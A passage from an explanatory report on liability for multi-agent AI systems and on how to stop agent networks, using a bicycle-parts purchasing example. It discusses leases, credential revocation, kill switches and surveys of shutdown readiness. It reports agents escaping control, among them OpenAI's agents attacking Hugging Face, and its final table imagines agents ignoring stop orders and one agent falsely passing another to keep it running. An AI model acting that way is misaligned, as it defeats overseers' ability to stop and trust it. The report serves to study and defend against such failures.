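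Collective responsibility makes sense for the bicycle maker's own agents and staff, because the company can pay compensation and change its procedures. The four lever makers have no common management, budget or spokesperson, so calling them collectively responsible does not settle which of them must pay or change its pricing.

Strict responsibility avoids the theorem's conclusion more directly, because it does not require that anyone could have foreseen the harm. Without the foreseeability condition, a deployer that helped to cause the outcome can bear all the responsibility, and the other three conditions still hold. However, the model leaves out the decision to deploy. It defines the critical outcome as one that nobody outside the loop can affect, so a director who approved the agents last year but takes no part in their daily work counts as having no causal effect. The loop would not exist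 if the director had refused, and once the model includes that decision, attributability no longer rules the director out. The theorem therefore does not refute the reply that people are responsible for creating and running the system.

Strict responsibility may make a careful deployer answer for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. For the lever makers, that responsibility could at least be limited to the extra money each one collected, whether or not its agent was the first to raise the price.

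## Who is liable for harm

The victim of a harm bears the loss unless a contract or a court shifts it to someone else, regardless of how responsibility ought to be divided. Victims of AI agents' mistakes mostly have to rely on laws written for people, companies and products.

Suppose the bicycle maker's mistaken order for 50,000 levers goes through, and the company loses $100,000 even after selling off the surplus. Its negotiating subagent runs on one developer's model, and the supplier's sales agent runs on another's. The mistake began when the sales agent switched units to boxes of ten without marking the change. The bicycle maker's software vendor had promised a spending cap, but it did not work.

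| Legal route | What the bicycle maker must prove | What is harder with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A broken promise, or a reason to cancel the deal | No person on either side may have read the terms |
| Agency law | The agent had, or appeared to have, authority from its principal | Authority may have passed through several agents |
| Negligence | A company owed it a duty of care, was careless and caused the loss | Each company can blame the other's agent |
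| Product liability | A defect caused damage of a kind the law covers | Each agent may work as designed and fail only in combination |
| Strict liability | The loss came from something for which the defendant must answer even without fault | The cause still needs proof |
| Joint liability | Two or more parties are liable for the same loss | The claim against each party needs its own evidence |

### Contract and agency law

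Contract law determines whether the bicycle maker owes the full price. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, software on both sides can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act lets an individual cancel after making some kinds of mistakes while dealing with another party's software, but it has no equivalent rule for mistakes made by software.

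American agency law treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense, but courts can still borrow the law's rules on authority. Under those rules, an agent binds its principal if the principal's conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent was authorised to make the deal. The bicycle maker probably gave that impression by providing a login and honouring earlier orders. But if the supplier's system had received an agent ID with a €40,000 limit, the supplier could hardly claim to have believed that the agent had authority for an order worth almost ten times as much.

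A related rule, respondeat superior, makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that this rule fails when agents delegate work across company boundaries, because no principal authorised that combination of agents. The lever order is an easier case, since each company chose the agent that negotiated for it. Srinivasan's objection would apply if the sales agent had brought in a freight broker's agent that neither company knew about.

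The bicycle maker's best argument in contract law is probably mistake. Courts may cancel a contract if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer of the software that profited knew, from writing it until the trades took place. It found that the programmer did not know of the other side's mistake and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades.

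That test suits a program whose author set its prices in advance. Nobody at the supplier wrote the sales agent's message about boxes, so a court might instead ask whether the supplier knew that its agent tended to switch units. If the bicycle maker won, it could return the surplus, and much of the loss would move to the supplier.

The bicycle maker also has a contract with its software vendor, which broke its promise to cap spending. But software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees, so if the bicycle maker pays $12,000 a year, it might recover no more than that.

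### Negligence and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A negligence claim must concern a company's own carelessness, such as releasing an agent without testing whether it keeps units consistent. Courts often reject such claims between businesses when the loss is purely financial. One exception is negligent misrepresentation, in which someone reasonably relies on a careless and misleading statement.

Jake Moffatt won a claim against Air Canada in February 2024 over incorrect information from the airline's website chatbot. The chatbot had said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, but another page on the site ruled out discounts after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Moffatt had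 no reason to check one page against another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision stands, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It is good evidence that a company will struggle to disown what its software tells a customer, but it does not settle what happens when the customer also uses software. The bicycle maker would have to argue that its subagent's reading of the message counts as reasonable reliance, although the message mentioned boxes.

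### Product liability and the EU directive

Product liability is a weak basis for a claim over the lever order. American courts generally don't let a business use it to recover money lost because a product worked badly, and they have disagreed about whether software is a product. When a product contains another company's parts, courts also have to separate the part-maker's liability from the assembler's. Srinivasan points out that this distinction assumes a fixed set of parts, whereas an orchestrator may choose other companies' agents while it runs. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product whose parts it never selected.

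The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The vendor of a consumer's agent therefore couldn't simply blame another company's agent if their interaction was foreseeable.

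Two provisions address the difficulty of proving what happened inside complex software:

- **Disclosure:** once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Presumptions:** the court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

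The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and the disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has. A person harmed by two companies' agents may need to sue both companies to obtain both sides of the agents' conversation, and neither company can disclose logs it has already deleted.

Suppose the supplier's agent sends a safety certificate for the wrong batch, the bicycle maker's agent accepts it, and a rider is hurt when a lever snaps. The rider can sue the bicycle maker for selling a defective bicycle and the supplier for making a defective part, without proving which agent misread the certificate. The companies can be jointly liable, in which case they have to settle their shares between themselves.

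The bicycle maker could not use the directive to recover its own $100,000. Only individuals can claim, not companies. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Businesses that lose money through agents' mistakes still depend on each country's contract and negligence law. Even if adopted, the disclosure rule would not have covered an ordinary purchasing agent.

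### How the liability rule changes who pays

Suppose a court accepts a claim for financial loss from the lever order, and no contract limits the claim. The court finds the supplier 50% at fault for the unmarked switch, the bicycle maker 30% for failing to check it, and the software vendor 20% for the faulty cap. Neither model developer is at fault. The last row of the table shows the outcome under a hypothetical new rule that makes the supplier strictly liable for its sales agent, with its liability reduced by any share due to the bicycle maker's proven fault.

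| Rule | All shares proved and everyone can pay | The vendor is bankrupt | Nobody's fault can be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with separate shares | Supplier $50,000, vendor $20,000, bicycle maker $30,000 | Supplier $50,000, bicycle maker $50,000 | Bicycle maker $100,000 |
| Fault, with joint liability | The same in the end, but the bicycle maker can collect $70,000 from either company | Supplier $70,000, bicycle maker $30,000 | Bicycle maker $100,000 |
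| Strict liability for the supplier | Supplier $70,000, of which it may reclaim $20,000 from the vendor; bicycle maker $30,000 | Supplier $70,000, bicycle maker $30,000 | Supplier $100,000 |

If the vendor cannot pay, joint liability protects the bicycle maker by making the supplier pay instead. It doesn't help if the evidence of fault is missing. Srinivasan says proving each agent's contribution is close to impossible without a record of what passed between the agents, and wants regulators to require a log at every handoff.

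Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each shooter prove that he had not caused the injury. A court could treat two careless companies the same way, but the victim would still have to prove that both had been careless.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it oddly makes the supplier pay $30,000 more when the evidence has disappeared. This gives the supplier a good reason to keep its logs and the bicycle maker a reason to lose its own, so courts would need to penalise either company for missing records. The rule also has to specify whose agent counts as the cause. If every deployer were liable for its own agent, the bicycle maker would be liable too, since its subagent confirmed the order.

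California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, changes less than these rules would. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' agents interact. The law's wording seems to cover all three, but it leaves open how much each should pay, because each can still dispute causation and argue that the others were at fault.

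### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns who is acting when a customer sends an agent to a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's anti-hacking law. A district court temporarily barred the assistant in March 2026, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban.

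*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a company suing under the federal law must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon failed to meet the access requirement. Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, so only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court considered the assistant a tool and the user the person who accessed the site. The California claim failed for the same reason.

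Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those users instead.

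Ropes & Gray advise developers that a product whose servers contact a website directly may get a different result. If the subagent runs on the servers of the bicycle maker's software vendor, those servers contact the supplier's site directly, and the vendor could not rely on the feature that protected Perplexity.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI could not blame an outside user for the attack on Hugging Face, because it had developed, deployed and instructed the agents itself. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking the same state anti-hacking law that Amazon had used, and cites AB 316 to block the argument that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI calls the suit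 "completely without merit".

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may help LASST. If an agent is a tool, then OpenAI was the one using these agents, which ran on its own systems. But the anti-hacking law requires knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

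OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June, but none showed that the agents would attack Hugging Face, and the people who restarted the tests did not know about all the warnings. A court may therefore have to decide whether a company knows something when separate teams each know part of it. AB 316 does not help with this, because it bars a company from blaming the AI but still allows it to deny knowledge.

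LASST also has to show that it can sue, since the agents attacked somebody else. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and argues that it had to divert work and resources to the incident. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible but not certain. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80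 times in testing.

The number of incidents could matter more than any theory about autonomous machines. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times will find it hard to argue that the next time was a surprise. It would matter how many of the incidents came before July and how similar they were. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces. Even if true, this would be a weak defence, because a whole industry can be careless.

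Both suits are at an early stage, and neither seeks compensation for Hugging Face. A ruling could establish when a developer is liable for the actions of agents it did not tell to attack anyone. It would not show how to divide a loss among several companies, because OpenAI filled every role.

### Proposals for assigning liability

Making the deployer liable is simple. The deployer chooses the agent's task and permissions and profits from its work, and a victim can usually find it more easily than the companies behind it. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The Commission did not adopt this in its own proposal. The main objection is that a deployer cannot inspect or repair the model. A small company might have to pay for a flaw it could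 not have discovered, or go bankrupt before paying the victim.

The developer can correct a model's flaw for every customer at once and usually has more money. If the sales agent's model often confuses units, one repair could prevent thousands of bad orders. But developers don't choose the tools and permissions that make such errors expensive. Srinivasan suggests, as one option, presuming that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. This would work better for a team of agents under one orchestrator than for a negotiation. In the lever order, the presumption would fall on the developer of the bicycle maker's orchestrator, even though the supplier's agent changed the unit.

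In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more flexible rule, under which whoever could have avoided a loss most cheaply should pay for it. Suppose a compulsory unit field on the supplier's order form would cost $500, a manual check of every large order would cost the bicycle maker $5,000 a year, and retraining a model would cost millions. The supplier should then pay, which would lead it to add the field. But a court can often identify the cheapest precaution only after a long investigation, and companies that cannot predict the outcome may each wait for somebody else to act. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by deciding in advance who pays in common transactions, much as IMDA's guidance already recommends structured messages.

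A liable company may also be unable to pay, a problem that compulsory insurance addresses. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal included it, on the model of car insurance. An insurer could also encourage precautions by charging less to a company that limits its agents' spending. However, insurers set car premiums using decades of accident records, and they have little comparable data on agents. One faulty model update could also cause thousands of claims on the same day. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. A government could cap the insured amount or cover extreme losses itself, though covering losses would leave taxpayers with part of the risk.

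Legal personhood, which companies already have, would allow an agent to own money, make contracts and be sued in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots. The best argument for it applies to agents whose owners nobody can find, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. If such an agent had to hold funds before it could trade, a victim could claim against those funds without finding the owner.

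More than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for AI in 2018, and Idaho and Utah have since ruled it out by law. The most practical objection is that an agent has only the money somebody gives it, so its owner could use it to avoid paying for harm. If the supplier's sales agent were a legal person with $5,000, and the supplier were no longer liable for the agent's actions, the bicycle maker could win its entire $100,000 claim and collect only $5,000. A required deposit could provide a fund for victims without making the agent a legal person.

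## How a network of agents is stopped

A company whose agents are still placing bad orders has to stop them before settling who pays for the loss. If the bicycle maker's purchasing manager notices the order for 50,000 levers while the agents are still working, the manager can close the program on screen, but there are other ways to intervene. The company, its vendor, the supplier and the model's developer each control different parts of the system, and each can stop some activity while the rest continues.

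### Where to stop an agent

| Stopping point | Who controls it | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | The deployer or the vendor that runs the software | One copy of the agent | Other copies, and actions already under way |
| Orchestrator | The deployer or its vendor | New assignments | Subagents that already have instructions |
| Subagents and scheduled tasks | The deployer, its vendor or an outside host | The remaining work | Anything missing from the deployer's list |
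| Credentials | The organisation that issued them | New requests to services that check them | The agent itself, and work that services have already accepted |
| Tools and platforms | Each service's operator | All use of that service | Use of other services |
| Access to the model | The company that runs the model | New output from that model | Ordinary scripts, and agents that switch to another model |
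| Model copies | Whoever holds the files | Restarts from those copies | Copies that other people hold |
| Computing hardware | The owner of the machines | Everything running on them | Work on other machines |

Cancelling even a single process does not always stop it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used toolkits for building agents by cancelling runs while a tool was working. The test programs used no AI model, so any failure came from the toolkit. In all six toolkits, in at least one set-up, the tool's action still took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In most cases, the tool was running in a separate thread, a strand of the program that the cancellation did not interrupt.

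Time limits had similar faults. In three of the toolkits, an action could take effect after the software had reported that time was up. OpenAI's toolkit avoided the problem by not allowing time limits on a type of tool it could not interrupt. Khan's tests show that these faults exist but do not measure how often they matter in practice.

Cancelling a credential is often more effective, because the service at the other end enforces it. *Nexus* (2026) describes an experiment in which a server sent an Android device a command to change a setting. The command completed within about ten seconds in all six runs where the device kept its credential, but in none of the six where the server replaced it. The blocked commands stayed in the queue and could still complete if somebody reconnected the device before they expired. A company that cancels a faulty agent's login should therefore empty its queue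 before restoring access.

Even several stops used together can miss work that an agent has already handed to another program. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has reserved something with an outside provider and left a message in a queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the process exit. Another program then picks up the message and completes the reservation. In the paper's tests, an action scheduled before the shutdown still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority. It failed when the receiving service also blocked work under the old authority.

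The model's developer can cut off a customer, which leaves that customer's agents unable to plan. But a simple script that repeats the lever order every Monday doesn't need a model, and the operator of MJ Rathbun used models from several companies.

Hardware gives the broadest control over a given set of machines. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a computing job whose 16 processes all needed regular signatures from one physical security device. The experimenters then unplugged the device, which by design must stop all 16 processes. The tests also exposed two faults. When 16 agents started at once, the device's replies were lost and all 16 wrongly halted, although the device was genuine. Another process stayed alive after finishing its work because it was still connected to the program that managed the device.

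### Why subagents outlive their orchestrator

Each subagent runs its own loop, usually outside the orchestrator's program, so it can keep working after the orchestrator closes. Nobody is waiting for the result any more, but the subagent continues until it finishes, it reaches a limit, or services refuse its requests.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose orchestrator starts 50 subagents to repair a company's software. Halfway through, the orchestrator begins to produce insecure code and the operator shuts it down. The subagents can keep publishing the insecure code until their credentials expire, which can take up to an hour.

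Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator shut down its subagents when it is shut down itself. They also recommend a maximum lifespan for each agent and caps on the number of subagents and requests. These limits are a necessary backup because an orchestrator that has crashed can't shut down its subagents. *xChk* (2026) describes a system that keeps a record, outside the agents, of which agent created which. Deleting an agent also revokes the keys of every agent descended from it. This works even if the orchestrator has crashed, but it misses any subagent that nobody registered.

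Cancelling every descendant can also stop too much. Suppose the bicycle maker's legal department uses the same certificate checker as the purchasing team. If the company stops the purchasing system and everything below it, the legal department loses its checker too. *VERA* (2026) proposes that a revocation should name the specific grant of authority that has ended. An agent with another valid grant stays active, while one that has lost all its grants must stop, even if it belongs to a different company. Zhu and Wang add that an agent that stays active must formally switch its work to the remaining grant. Otherwise the certificate checker could continue purchasing tasks because the legal department still needs it.

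### Stop messages and leases

An operator can stop many agents by sending each one a message. This can take effect within a second, but the operator must know about every agent and be able to reach it, and each agent's software must act on the message. Common interfaces do not guarantee that the software will do so. Google Cloud's *Method*, a documentation page for cancelling another agent's task, says that updates will end only "if supported". Under *CancelTask*, from the defence company Anduril, the system can cancel a task immediately if it hasn't yet sent it to an agent. After that, the agent decides whether the task can be cancelled and may reject the request. Rejection can be justified when a task is dangerous to abandon, but it means the operator can't count on the message as an emergency stop.

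A lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. The supplier's site might accept an order only if the bicycle maker has renewed the subagent's permission within the last 30 seconds. To stop the subagent, the bicycle maker stops renewing its permission. No message has to reach the subagent, so a lease works even against agents that are lost, cut off or ignoring instructions. But an expired lease doesn't end the subagent's process, and it has no effect at a site that doesn't check leases.

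Engineers use the word "heartbeat" for both leases and ordinary status signals, so the two are easy to confuse. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), each agent regularly reports that it is running. If it stays silent for two and a half reporting intervals, a server marks it as unreachable and notifies observers. The observers then know that contact has been lost, but the agent may still be working.

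In Deochake's design the signal runs the other way, from parent to subagent. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds, and the subagent must attach a recent one to each request. The service receiving the request checks the heartbeat with a stored key and its own clock, so the service does not need to contact anyone. Deochake tested this with five workers running on GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary tokens that lasted an hour, the workers made 175 tool calls in the 45 seconds after the parent was gone, and could have continued for most of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that.

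The comparison somewhat favors leases, since the ordinary tokens remained valid until they expired. A service that checks with the issuer on every request could reject a revoked token much sooner, but the issuer's information may be out of date. *OpenAgenet* (2026) notes that a revocation may pass through several stored copies, and says that a check should therefore report where its information came from and when.

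The drawback of a lease is that a lost renewal looks the same as a stop order. In Deochake's simulations, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests when a tenth of the heartbeats went missing, but an interruption of 40 seconds would freeze every agent in the group. A longer lease would let agents keep working through the interruption, but it would also give a faulty agent more time to act. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can keep renewing the permission until the services are told to reject that key. For most companies it makes sense to use both a stop message, which is faster, and a lease, which stops the agents the message doesn't reach.

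### How many actions a delay allows

Suppose a company orders a stop when n agents are each taking r actions a minute, on credentials valid for another T minutes. If nothing else stops them, they can take up to

n × r × T

further actions. With 500 agents, two actions a minute and 15 minutes left, that is 500 × 2 × 15 = 15,000. If the credentials last only 30 seconds, it is 500 × 2 × 0.5 = 500. Deochake's recommended settings have a worst case of 40 seconds, which would allow 667.

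Faster agents also take more actions before they are stopped, and *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that systems designed around people's working pace have neglected this. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, proposes credentials that expire after a set number of uses. In a simulation, an agent making 100 requests per unit of time made 6,000 unauthorised requests when its credential lasted 60 units, 500 when a stop message took five units to arrive, and 50 when its credential was limited to 50 uses.

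The table applies these methods to the 500 agents, assuming that every credential is fresh when the company orders the stop.

| Type of credential | At 2 actions a minute | At 200 actions a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts 15 minutes | 15,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Lasts 30 seconds | 500 | 50,000 |
| Lasts 10 uses | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The 30-second lease is better for slow agents, and the limit on uses is better for fast ones. A credential can have both limits and expire at whichever comes first.

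None of these credentials makes up for slow detection. If staff take an hour to notice the problem, the slower agents have already taken 60,000 actions. The 30-second lease then cuts the total by about a fifth, from 75,000 to 60,500. The formula also treats all actions alike, although 500 stock queries may do no harm and one order can cost €380,000. Short leases and low use limits therefore matter most for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

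### Stopping without causing more damage

Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm. Suppose the bicycle maker cuts off the negotiating subagent after the supplier has taken payment but before the subagent has recorded the order. The stock spreadsheet shows no levers on the way, so the next agent may buy them again, and the agent that plans factory shifts may expect a shortage and cancel a week of assembly. If the trace existed only in the subagent's memory, the evidence of what went wrong is lost. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a forced shutdown of a widely used model could disrupt daily work around the world.

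Restarting carries risks too. Khan found that the Python and JavaScript versions of the toolkit LangGraph repeated an action when a paused run resumed, because they restart the interrupted step. Three other toolkits kept finished work and did not repeat it. A company can guard against repeated payments by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank or supplier rejects a duplicate.

A safer pause could go as follows:

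1. Stop the orchestrator from assigning work, and suspend scheduled tasks.
2. Let short, harmless actions finish, and set a deadline after which all credentials end.
3. Save the traces and the agents' state where the agents cannot change them.
4. Compare the agents' records with those of the bank, the supplier and other outside services.
5. Reverse whatever the company can still reverse.
6. Restart with new permissions once somebody has found the cause.

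*HearthNet* (2026), a design for agents that run a smart home, handles the fourth step by sorting a failed agent's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. The system closes the confirmed tasks. It reissues a task in progress only if another agent can do it and obtain a new lease. Otherwise, it tries again later or refers the task to a person. If the failed agent comes back with an expired lease, the system rejects its commands. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that stopping an agent does not delete the records about it.

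Rollback is easiest inside a company's own systems, where staff can restore a database from a backup. Elsewhere, the company usually has to take a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling an order or requesting a refund. It can't unsend a file listing customers' injuries that 300 dealers have already received. A short delay before consequential actions take effect would give staff time to withdraw them. Reid and colleagues say human reviewers need the authority to do this, as well as to pause a workflow and revoke access to tools.

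When agents are attacking something, an orderly pause gives them time to continue, so the company should instead cut credentials and network connections first and accept that work will be left half-finished. It needs to decide in advance which kind of stop to use for which agents, because staff will have little time to argue about it during an incident.

Drills show whether the plan works. The bicycle maker could give its agents harmless test orders, kill the orchestrator without warning and measure the time until the test supplier refuses the last request. Staff would then check whether any scheduled task had run and whether the records matched. Reid and colleagues also recommend introducing faults, such as missing subagents, late replies and contradictory results, to see whether the whole system recovers.

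### What automated trading shows

Stock markets have long had to stop programs that act faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order-routing software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders because it did not track which customer orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made some 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

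Knight owned the software and the servers, but its staff did not know which part was at fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code there too. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff did not act on them. The firm also had no adequate procedure for responding to such an incident. OpenAI's staff similarly received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the run continue.

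Knight was already subject to the Commission's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's open orders automatically if its connection drops, which works much like a lease.

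Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading without anyone having to find the faulty program. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. At 20%, they close until the next day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the markets reopened each time. A badly designed breaker can make a sell-off worse. China introduced one in January 2016 that ended trading early on two of its first four days. Regulators suspended it that week, after critics argued that investors were rushing to sell before the next halt.

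The comparison works well for an online marketplace or a payment network, whose operator could cap each agent's spending, cancel a company's open orders on request and pause all agents' purchases if volume suddenly rose tenfold. The comparison fails for agents that have no common exchange. A stock exchange receives its orders in a standard format and knows which firm sent each one. Agents work through email, code repositories, wikis and shopping sites, and no operator can pause them all. There is also no equivalent of the S&P 500 to trigger a halt. The 13,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German wiki in a week would hardly show up in any measure of internet traffic.

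### Fewer means of stopping agents outside one organisation

In a singular setting, the deployer and its vendors control almost every stopping point in the table except the model developer's own copies. The deployer can work through these points without asking a competitor or a stranger for help, but the process can still be slow. OpenAI took ten days to be sure that it had switched everything off.

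In a federated setting, the bicycle maker can stop its own agents and cancel the credentials it issued, but it has to ask the supplier or the marketplace to stop the supplier's sales agent. Their agreement should therefore state who may pause a negotiation, how quickly each side must respond and what happens to orders in progress. The marketplace can also give every participant a short lease and exclude an agent by not renewing it, even if the agent's owner doesn't respond. A government order to stop an agent also has to reach someone who has one of these powers.

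If the search subagent found a supplier on the open web, the bicycle maker can block messages, revoke any access it has granted and complain to the company that hosts the supplier's agent, if it can identify that company. It may never learn whether the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang prove that if an outside service reveals nothing about its pending work and offers no way to block that work, nobody outside can reliably tell whether the service has stopped or still has a delayed action waiting. They recommend recording such cases as unknown and never treating silence as proof of shutdown.

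If anyone can download a model, its developer cannot stop agents by cutting off access to it. A company that runs such a model itself can have an advantage, since it controls both the model and the agents. Agents that run on other people's copies are harder to stop. Services can still reject their requests, and a cloud provider can close a rented server, but if an agent runs on its owner's computer, only the owner can readily switch it off.

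### Whether organisations can stop their agents

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 professionals for its 2026 poll. 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour (ISACA, *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and regularly tested it (ISACA, *The AI Security Gap*). A further 39% did not know whether a documented process existed (IDM, *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*).

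Some of the 56% who didn't know the answer may have colleagues who do, so their organisations may still be able to stop their systems. The low share with a tested process is more worrying. The questions covered AI systems in general, and a group of agents with its own subagents would probably take longer to stop than a single chatbot.

American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates its evidence. The survey behind it asked 230 US bankers in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% chose kill switches and another 38% chose reporting failures to regulators. A bank that is least prepared in one of these areas may still have a kill switch or a reporting process.

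Companies seem better equipped to watch agents than to stop them. TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* reports that 56% to 59% of organisations in one survey had measures such as monitoring and human review, but only 37% to 40% had measures such as kill switches and network isolation. A company press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, reports that only 30% of organisations had robust, tested ways to roll back agents' harmful actions. Some companies do not know about all the agents they would have to stop. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a survey of 418 IT and security professionals commissioned by Token Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem.

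However, the communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers, and the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of the enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance, possibly because they were better at noticing problems. Most large companies can therefore withdraw a product they know about. But taking a customer-service agent off a website is much easier than finding every subagent and scheduled task it has started.

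## Whether agents comply with shutdown

Unlike cancelling an agent's login, sending it a stop message works only if the agent acts on the message. If the bicycle maker's purchasing manager tells the negotiating subagent to stop and orders keep reaching the supplier, the subagent may have disregarded the message. There are other possible explanations, and each has a different remedy.

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
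|---|---|---|
| The order never arrived | The subagent's server has lost its connection | Leases and cancelled credentials, which need no message |
| The agent misread the order | It takes "stop" to mean "make no new offers" and still confirms the last one | A fixed stop command that also covers unfinished work |
| The agent put its task first | It understands the message but buys the levers before closing | An explicit priority for shutdown, better training, and a supplier's system that refuses the order |
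| The agent protected another agent | The certificate checker has to grade the negotiator's accuracy and reports a false pass, so the negotiator stays in use | Taking such decisions away from agents |

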